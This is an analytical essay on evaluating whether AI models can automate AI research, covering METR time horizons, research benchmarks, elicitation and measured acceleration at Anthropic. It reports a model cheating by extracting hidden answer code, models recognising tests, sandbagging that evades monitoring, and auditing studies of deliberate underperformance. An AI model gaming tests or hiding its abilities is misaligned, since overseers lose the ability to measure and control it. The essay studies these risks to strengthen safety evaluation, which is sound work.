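The reply is therefore reasonable, on the evidence up to November 2026, for a developer who wants to rule out a runaway. It is weaker as a defence of an inability claim that depends on a test score, because a single jump can take a model past a capability threshold even if improvement soon levels off.

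### Extra proxy tasks

An inability claim that covers these routes needs proxy tasks for each. The tasks below are based on the experiments above, and evaluators would run them in a sealed environment.

| Route | Task | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Spend several days improving the code of its own scaffold | The new version does much better on research tasks that had no part in the run |
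| Program search | Improve training code, chip-level code or a data filter against a scoring function | The changes save a substantial share of the cost of a realistic training run |
| Self-made data | Write problems and training material for a copy of itself, with no outside data | The copy improves on unseen tasks, and improves again in a second round |
| Weights | Edit a copy of its own weights without gradients | The copy improves on unseen tasks by more than a change of settings would achieve |
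| Computation | Repeat the research tests with 10 and 100 times as many tokens and copies | The score is still rising at the largest budget |
| Copies | Obtain extra computing power in a simulated cloud service and start a copy there | The copy runs and pays for itself |

OpenAI's system card already covers part of this ground with tests of kernel-writing (writing fast code for AI chips) and post-training.

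Evaluators should run the tasks on scaffolds, data and weights in two versions. In one, the model gets a ready-made program that tests its changes and rejects the bad ones. In the other, it has to write that program itself. The ready-made version corresponds to the developer-led scenario, where staff can supply whatever the model lacks. If evaluators had run only the other version, they might have concluded that a 0.8-billion-parameter model could not improve its own weights at all.

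Comparing the model with random search also helps show whether a much weaker model could make the same gains. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding. It is reassuring if the model doesn't understand itself well, but that doesn't remove the risk. If random changes produce the same gain, even a very weak model could get it by running the search, and no test of the model's ability could rule that out. The developer would then have to argue that the total gain from searching is too small to matter.

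The tasks also need several rounds, with the improved system doing the work in each new round. Evaluators can then compare it with the original system in the same role, as Srikanth and colleagues tried to do. Their difficulty with noise and cost shows that one run of each system is not enough. If the developer can't afford enough runs to tell the two systems apart, it can report the size of the gain, but it can't claim that the gains don't build on one another.

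## What tests of research tasks show

Premise 3 of the inability argument is that the model fails tests that any system at level L would pass. This was easy to show in 2023, when GPT-4 failed about half of the programming tasks that took a person four minutes. Models now pass many of the tests that evaluators built to measure AI research ability, but they mostly fail on work that has no clear goal or automatic score.

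### Public tests of research engineering

METR introduced RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts. Its seven problems include speeding up code for AI chips and fine-tuning language models, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* explains. A program scores each solution. At launch, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

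MLE-bench, also from 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. It compares an agent's results with the human leaderboards. When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's o1-preview did well enough for at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions. A medal shows that an agent can compete with people at fitting a model to data once the organisers have chosen the problem and the measure of success.

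PaperBench (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 published AI papers by writing the code from scratch. An AI judge marks the work against a detailed list of criteria. The best agent at launch, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. A high score would show that an agent can carry out a research plan, but PaperBench doesn't test whether it can choose which ideas to study, because those come from the papers.

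Agents have since become much better at this kind of work. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on one benchmark for reproducing published results, and had saturated it fifteen months later. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

People still seem to make better use of large budgets than AI agents do. In July, METR (2026) wrote that agents still do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, citing RE-Bench and PaperBench as examples. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon picks all the fruit within its reach, so doubling its budget from $1,000 to $2,000 may not double the gain. METR expects this pattern to end at some point. If agents then gave better returns than people at every budget, across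 all of frontier AI research, that research would be automated by many definitions.

### Timed training of a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to 4o4 AI, contestants must reach a set error rate on a standard body of text using eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contest is tiny compared with frontier training but uses similar methods. Muon, a way of updating a network's weights that first appeared in the speedrun, is now widely used.

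METR gave AI agents a version of the training code that already ran in about 86 seconds, with roughly $10,000 to spend per run. It estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve the same improvement as the agent. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that people need about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300.

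The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the better agents' changes were usable, but that most only adjusted parameters. METR concluded that agents working alone had not dramatically affected progress on the speedrun. It did not test people working with agents, or newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. A much larger search may do better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a large automated search by the company Prime Intellect in which agents reportedly beat the speedrun's human baseline.

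Anthropic uses a similar task to test each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It can test each rewrite and try again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop*.

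This is a very large improvement in less than a year, but it does not mean that Claude became 17 times as good at research. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code is far from optimal. In the speedrun, people had already made training more than 30 times as fast before METR's agents started, and the best agent made it another 1.5% faster. Anthropic's result is strong evidence that Claude can optimise code. Audience Intelligence describes the task as original research, but Anthropic chose the goal and wrote the checks, so the result is weak evidence about whether Claude could decide what to optimise.

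### METR's time horizon

Tests with different scoring systems are hard to compare, so METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the model can run.

To compute it, METR first has skilled people do the tasks, or estimates how long they would take. The model then attempts the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The curve can be written as

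P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, P is 50%.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply that b is about 0.58. By the same curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes, but would still complete about a third of 16-hour tasks. The 50% horizon therefore overstates the model's usefulness to someone who needs reliable work, but may understate it for a company that can run many copies and easily recognise a correct answer.

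The horizon has grown quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating |
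| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About one working week |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The recent values are also much less certain than the early ones. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of what it could not do.

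In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But The Decoder reported that only five were designed to take 16 hours or more. If a model solved four of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 28% to 99%. Because of this uncertainty, METR gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

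Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% range 5 to 40) if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR said that none of these was a robust measurement.

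METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR said this did not change its conclusions. The judgement also covers only full automation, level (e) on the ladder, and a model could fall well short of that and still do all the work of a junior researcher.

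METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

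Critics doubt that these figures describe real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several limits that METR had acknowledged in its original tasks. Each task had to be scorable by a program, none involved working with other agents, and few penalised mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. A researcher who shares scarce chips with colleagues faces all the difficulties that these tasks mostly lacked.

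In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He estimates that AI agents succeed on 80% of research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's tasks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. METR's timing method could explain some of this gap, but not all of it, because METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI also reports that its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which suggests a horizon well below a working week.

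METR's human times are also biased in the other direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that people could use AI help on the RE-Bench tasks, which would make them faster and lower the models' measured horizons. More important for an inability argument, a horizon of a week on METR's tasks does not show that a model can do a week of ordinary research.

### Questions without a known answer

Kirgis and colleagues designed their experiment to test the part of research that these benchmarks leave out. They gave agents six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same question as the papers' authors without seeing their findings. The answers cannot be in the model's training data, and the graders have spent months on the problem.

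One paper examined the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables has changed in character. Both were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The agents handled the engineering well and fixed every technical problem except a fault in their scaffold. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

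The agents did worse when those ideas needed proper testing. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left, but it used them to write a paper claiming that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

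Feedback did not lead the agents to fix their underlying problems. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. They also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

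A poor scaffold might have caused these failures, so the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent used real data, which was a clear improvement, but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget for model use in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at AI research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. The study did not give human researchers the same six days, so it cannot show how well they would have done. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published most of the evidence so that others could check their interpretation. But the two cases show that capable agents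 can do all the engineering in a research project and still fail at the research. Someone who saw only a high score on RE-Bench could easily miss this failure.

Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and the main ACL conference accepted a paper that another system, Zochi, prepared with some human help. These results are weak evidence of reliable research ability, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

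### Why automatic scoring makes such a difference

An automatic score helps with training as well as search, because developers can use it to reward correct answers in reinforcement learning. This is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction.

METR's November update points to the same divide. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

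The divide might not last if AI can learn to recognise good research reliably, because developers could then use its judgements as a reward to train models to do better research. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers correctly rejected every draft from the agents' own review process. But both final papers were poor, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

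Kirgis and colleagues also say that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended work and how much consists of improving well-defined measures. If most of it consists of improving such measures, agents could greatly speed up a company's progress while failing every shadow evaluation. By contrast, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed relies on an index of easily verified tasks, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, and may therefore overstate the improvement in other work.

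### Which levels the tests can exclude

A rule-out based on premise 3 needs a test that the model fails, so it no longer works once the model passes nearly every task. A high score does not prove that the model has reached L, because the test may leave out other necessary skills, but it cannot support the claim that the model is below L.

When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it could cite a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an upper estimate of less than six hours, to support its finding that the risk from automated AI research was low. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper estimates were too high for the time horizon to support such a finding, so METR had to rely on other evidence.

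Evaluators can write harder tasks, but timing people on a month-long task takes a month of skilled work per person, and a reliable average needs several people. If models' horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from one working week to one working month in about seven months. By the time evaluators had built and timed the new tasks, models might already do many of them.

Models still fail open-ended tests, but those failures rule out only the higher levels. In the shadow evaluations, the agents could not abandon a failing approach and try another, which places them below (d). The evaluations are not evidence that the agents were below (c), because most junior researchers would also fail to write a NeurIPS paper on a new question in six days without a supervisor.

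The tests therefore can't rule out that models have reached (c), the level that matters most in the developer-led scenario, because the well-specified tasks are too easy and the open-ended projects are too hard. A better test would give models and junior researchers the same several weeks of ordinary junior-level assignments, with feedback from a supervisor. METR's evaluation-design task comes close. If junior researchers could design evaluations that METR's staff found useful, the models' failure to do so would be direct evidence that they had not reached (c).

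## Whether failing a test shows inability

Models still fail some tests of AI research, and a developer who relies on those failures has to show that the models lacked the ability to pass, which is premise 4. A failure can mislead if the testers used too little computation, weak tools or a poor scaffold, if the test left out help that the model would have in real use, or if the model recognised the test and held back. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, is meant to prevent these errors, but it may be getting harder. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

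### What better tools and further training add

In September 2026, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The test places an agent in game-like environments without instructions, and people solve nearly all of them. The standard set-up, which produced the lower score, deletes the model's reasoning after every move so that the organisers can compare different companies' models fairly. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the higher score came from a set-up that let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

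Rival developers cannot use that scaffold, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, so the lower score may be fairer for ranking companies. But a claim that a model is unable to do something has to be based on the higher score, because a company doing its own research would choose whichever scaffold worked best.

METR (2024) measured such gains on 195 tasks to help developers allow for them. With the same simple scaffold, the original GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, and a version that OpenAI had post-trained succeeded 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, though the increase could be due to chance. Two ready-made agents did worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so testers can easily understate a model's ability by choosing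 the wrong scaffold.

METR took the results as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model much further once its developer has trained it well. The results are weak evidence about AI research, since only one of the 195 tasks was a machine learning experiment. METR also had limited access to the model and left many obvious techniques untried. But it chose tasks whose difficulty would reveal differences between these agents, which may have exaggerated the gains.

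Eight points may be a large gain on one test and a small one on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore express gains in terms of training compute:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the computing power developers would need to reach the improved score by training alone. In one of the paper's examples, training with 200 times as much computing power raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better way of selecting among the model's answers raised it by 8 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, C′ in this example is 200^(8/20), or about 8, times C.

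Most of the techniques in the paper had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. On the same mathematics test, a gain of 5 would add about 6 points and a gain of 20 about 11. The individual estimates are rough because they come from published results, which may show each technique at its best. The measure also works poorly for agent scaffolds, since a model without one often cannot attempt the task.

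### How far below the threshold a score must be

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50% on a set of research tasks, and better tooling has typically multiplied scores by a factor *f*. The measured score then has to be below 50% divided by *f*. The gains described above give very different answers:

| Past gain | Factor | Score must be below |
|---|---|---|
| METR's better tools and prompts (30% to 38%) | 1.27 | 39% |
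| Astra's scaffold on ARC-AGI-3 (62.7% to 99.9%) | 1.59 | 31% |
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 (5% to 30%) | 6 | 8% |

The last row matters if a developer tests an early version of a model, before post-training is complete.

The developer also has to allow for measurement error. METR's scores of 30% and 38% were uncertain by about 6 points either way, so with a factor of 1.27 the measured score should be below about 33%. If the developer expects two such improvements before the next assessment, the combined factor is 1.27 × 1.27, or about 1.6, and the limit falls to about 25%. Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques aimed at the same task partly overlap, in which case multiplying the factors is too cautious. A safety case should still use a factor near the top of the observed range rather than a typical one, because about half of all gains will be larger than the median.

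The formula also fails for a model that scores zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. Such a model might solve many of the tasks if it were given one missing tool. Testers therefore need easier versions of the tasks, on which the model has some success, to estimate how far it is from the threshold.

Another way to build in a margin is to lower the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 rule, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate as low as 5%.

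### Help that the test leaves out

A model that works alone in a test may, in real use, have a supervisor, the company's code and records of failed experiments, and thousands of copies of itself to work with. Even modest help can greatly increase the share of long projects it completes. Suppose a project has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Working alone, it completes about 35% of projects. If a researcher catches and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the model completes about 90% of projects.

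Many of the long tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with human help might have counted as failures in a test of unaided work.

For misuse by outsiders, testers can partly solve the problem by acting as the users. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this works if the red team is more capable than the people it represents. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use a model. This condition is much harder to meet for AI research in the developer-led scenario, where the users are the company's own researchers. They know the model best and can retrain it, so a small evaluation team is unlikely to get more out of it than they can. A better test would have some of those researchers use the model on their ordinary projects and compare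 their progress with that of colleagues working without it.

### Models that recognise tests

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, its first release rated High for AI self-improvement, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

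A model that recognises a test may still do its best, so these figures do not show that either model held back. They also give no reason to doubt the High rating, because passing a test is good evidence of ability whatever the model knows about the test. Conclusions that a model lacks an ability are more open to doubt. OpenAI judged that a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach the High threshold, and that judgement would be less secure if Sol held back when it recognised a test.

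OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models could deliberately underperform without detection. It reports that the model could do this in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. The tests show what the model can do under instruction, and OpenAI did not report that it does this unprompted. But the results weaken an older reassurance from Redwood Research, which thought that the models of the time were not capable enough to underperform on selected tasks.

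Researchers also struggle to detect when a model performs below its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and only two after it was allowed to train the models.

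### The circularity

An inability argument is supposed to hold even if the model is misaligned. Its main evidence is a low test score, which shows inability only if the model tried. The argument therefore depends on the cooperation of a model that may be uncooperative. Redwood Research compares this to a prison warden who tests how clever a prisoner is by telling the prisoner to try to escape.

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before the test, that a model has the dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes 95% of the time if it tries, and a model without it always fails. The table shows the chance that a model has the ability despite failing the test.

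| Share of capable models that would hold back | Chance that a model is capable after failing |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One in four | 7% |
| All | 20% |

In the last row, failing the test provides no evidence of inability. A developer who wants the argument to cover every misaligned model has to account for that case.

The developer could reply that this particular model would not deliberately underperform on the test. That may be true, but it is an argument from trustworthiness. To argue from inability, the developer needs evidence that depends less on the model's cooperation.

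### Fine-tuning on the task

Training changes a model's weights regardless of the model's aims. If deliberately underperforming lowers the model's score in training, training will tend to remove that behavior.

Recent experiments support this. Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of every underperforming model by training it on a single correct demonstration of the test task. Some honest models also improved, which made it hard to tell them from the underperforming ones. That matters less for an inability claim, because the developer can use the higher score. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got similar results by altering models' internal activity without retraining them. In eleven models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the underperforming score and the honest one.

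But in both studies, researchers had trained the models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for holding back may be harder to correct. Le and colleagues found that which alteration was needed depended on whether the underperformance came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Testers would not know in advance which of these, if any, resembled a real case.

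Fine-tuning is also harder to apply to AI research. The tests in the contest had clear right answers, and training on demonstrations of other tasks did not restore performance. A developer testing whether a model can do all of a junior researcher's work might therefore need demonstrations of that work, which take weeks to produce. The contest's demonstrations came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than those being tested, but a developer assessing its best model may have no stronger model to provide them.

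People could write the demonstrations instead, but their methods may not suit the model. Redwood Research notes that agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training agents to work like people could make them worse. Failure after fine-tuning is therefore good evidence of inability on short tasks with clear answers, but much weaker evidence on long research projects.

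### Everyday use

Evidence from ordinary work is particularly useful for judging a model's ability to do AI research, because developers want their models to be good at it. A model that withheld this ability in general, not just in tests, would have to resist what Redwood Research calls "an army of ML engineers trying to make them better at research". Withholding it is therefore less likely than withholding an ability that developers rarely try to improve, such as designing weapons. If staff who use the model every day and want it to succeed still cannot get good research out of it, its failure in a test is better evidence that it lacks the ability.

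However, this evidence arrives late. A company has to let a model do some research to find out whether it speeds up the work, and a misaligned model could already do harm during that period. Ordinary use also provides little evidence about the unauthorised scenario, because few users give a model weeks of time and a large supply of chips to pursue its own projects.

### Agreement among independent testers

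Several teams are unlikely to make the same mistake with a scaffold. If each of three teams had a 30% chance of missing an ability, and their errors were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But if the model recognises all three tests and holds back, the teams' errors are related, and their agreement adds little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Testers of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes got different results. On OpenAI's own biological tests, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and in effect held back. The groups may also have measured different skills. When results conflict, a claim that a model can't do something should rest on its highest valid score.

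### Trends across many models

A model that deliberately underperforms might score well below what its size and training would predict, or fail easy tasks while passing harder ones. Redwood Research argues that models would struggle, at least in the earliest cases, to underperform by just enough to stay on a smooth trend. Low scores across a long series of models from several developers are also harder to attribute to deliberate underperformance than one model's low score on one test.

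Trends in particular research skills are often not smooth, though. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra's result on OpenAI's NanoGPT test, which resembles the speedrun, as "a huge jump". If real ability can rise that suddenly, a model could make the same jump, hide it and still appear to be on trend. The comparison also assumes that the earlier models in the series did their best, which becomes less likely as more of them recognise tests.

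## How much AI already speeds up AI development

A developer that can't rely on test results can look at how fast its models are improving. That speed reflects the work of the whole company, which is what premise 2 of the inability argument concerns in the developer-led scenario. Underperformance is also less of a problem with this measure, because if the newest models held back on benchmarks, progress would look slower than it was, so holding back can't explain a sudden speedup. However, it is hard to work out how much of the speed comes from AI.

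### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people without payment. Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly for data analysis. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

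Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, but METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

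METR had considered a clear acceleration unlikely, because returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on computing power, so it does not seem to have set out to find this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's team had not expected it.

### The slope before and after October 2025

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. According to The Indian Express, the data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

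Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, puts the recent trend in METR's graph at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4, as Lorica reports. Most versions still gave around 2, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, which is based on an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Including unreleased models also affects the result. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models, as Infobae explains.

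Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong tasks or that the baseline period was unusually slow.

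A separate calculation gave a similar answer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, just below the factor of 2 in Anthropic's threshold. The two calculations are not fully independent, because Anthropic supplied the data for both.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

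METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute than before, but its use had already been growing. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez these can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

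The 80% applies to the increase in speed, not to the total. If the old speed is 1 and the new speed is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take about seven months.

The table repeats the calculation for other totals and shares. "A majority" could mean little more than 50%, so the first column shows that case.

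| Total speed, compared with before | If AI caused 50% of the rise | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 (central measurement) | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.8 |
| 3.0 (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.00 | 2.60 | 3.0 |

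With AI's share fixed at 80%, the confidence interval for the total implies a speed from AI alone of between 1.4 and 2.4. Uncertainty about the share matters less, because it moves the central figure only between about 1.5 and 1.9. If the effects of AI and the other causes multiply instead of adding up, AI's part is 1.9^0.8, which is still about 1.7.

The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, but the 80% describes October 2026. If AI's share was smaller at first, its average effect over the year was below 1.7. For October 2026, METR's judgement of about 2 implies a speed of about 1.8 from AI alone.

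Every figure in the table is above 1. Unless METR is badly wrong about both the acceleration and its cause, a developer in Anthropic's position can no longer claim that its models cannot speed up the development of their successors. It can only claim that the speedup is too small to be dangerous, and to support that claim it must specify a number above which the speedup would be dangerous.

AI models mostly help people work faster, and the evidence does not show that they could replace those people. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them rather than through fully autonomous work, though there are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make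 the most important contributions to model training on its own. One researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In that example, people supply the ideas and recognise the good results, while Claude makes the ideas easy to try. A model can do this without being able to choose a research programme, which is level (d) on the ladder.

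Some staff gave other explanations. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. In another quotation, a researcher favours an explanation that does not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation, so outsiders can't judge whether METR was right to give it little weight.

### What the companies count

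Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's research work that Claude "leads" (level AL4 on the index's scale). That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The ratings warrant caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them, and a model might misjudge how much people had contributed.

Even if the ratings are right, the work that Claude leads is probably not enough to explain the acceleration. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, and that Claude does all of that work without using any staff time. Staff can then spend all their time on the other 74%, which raises output by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Under Greenblatt's rule, the pace of progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. This estimate may be too low, because agents may also do experiments that nobody would have had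 time for, or too high, because supervision takes time. But the gap between 1.2 and 1.7 suggests that much of the gain comes from tasks that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

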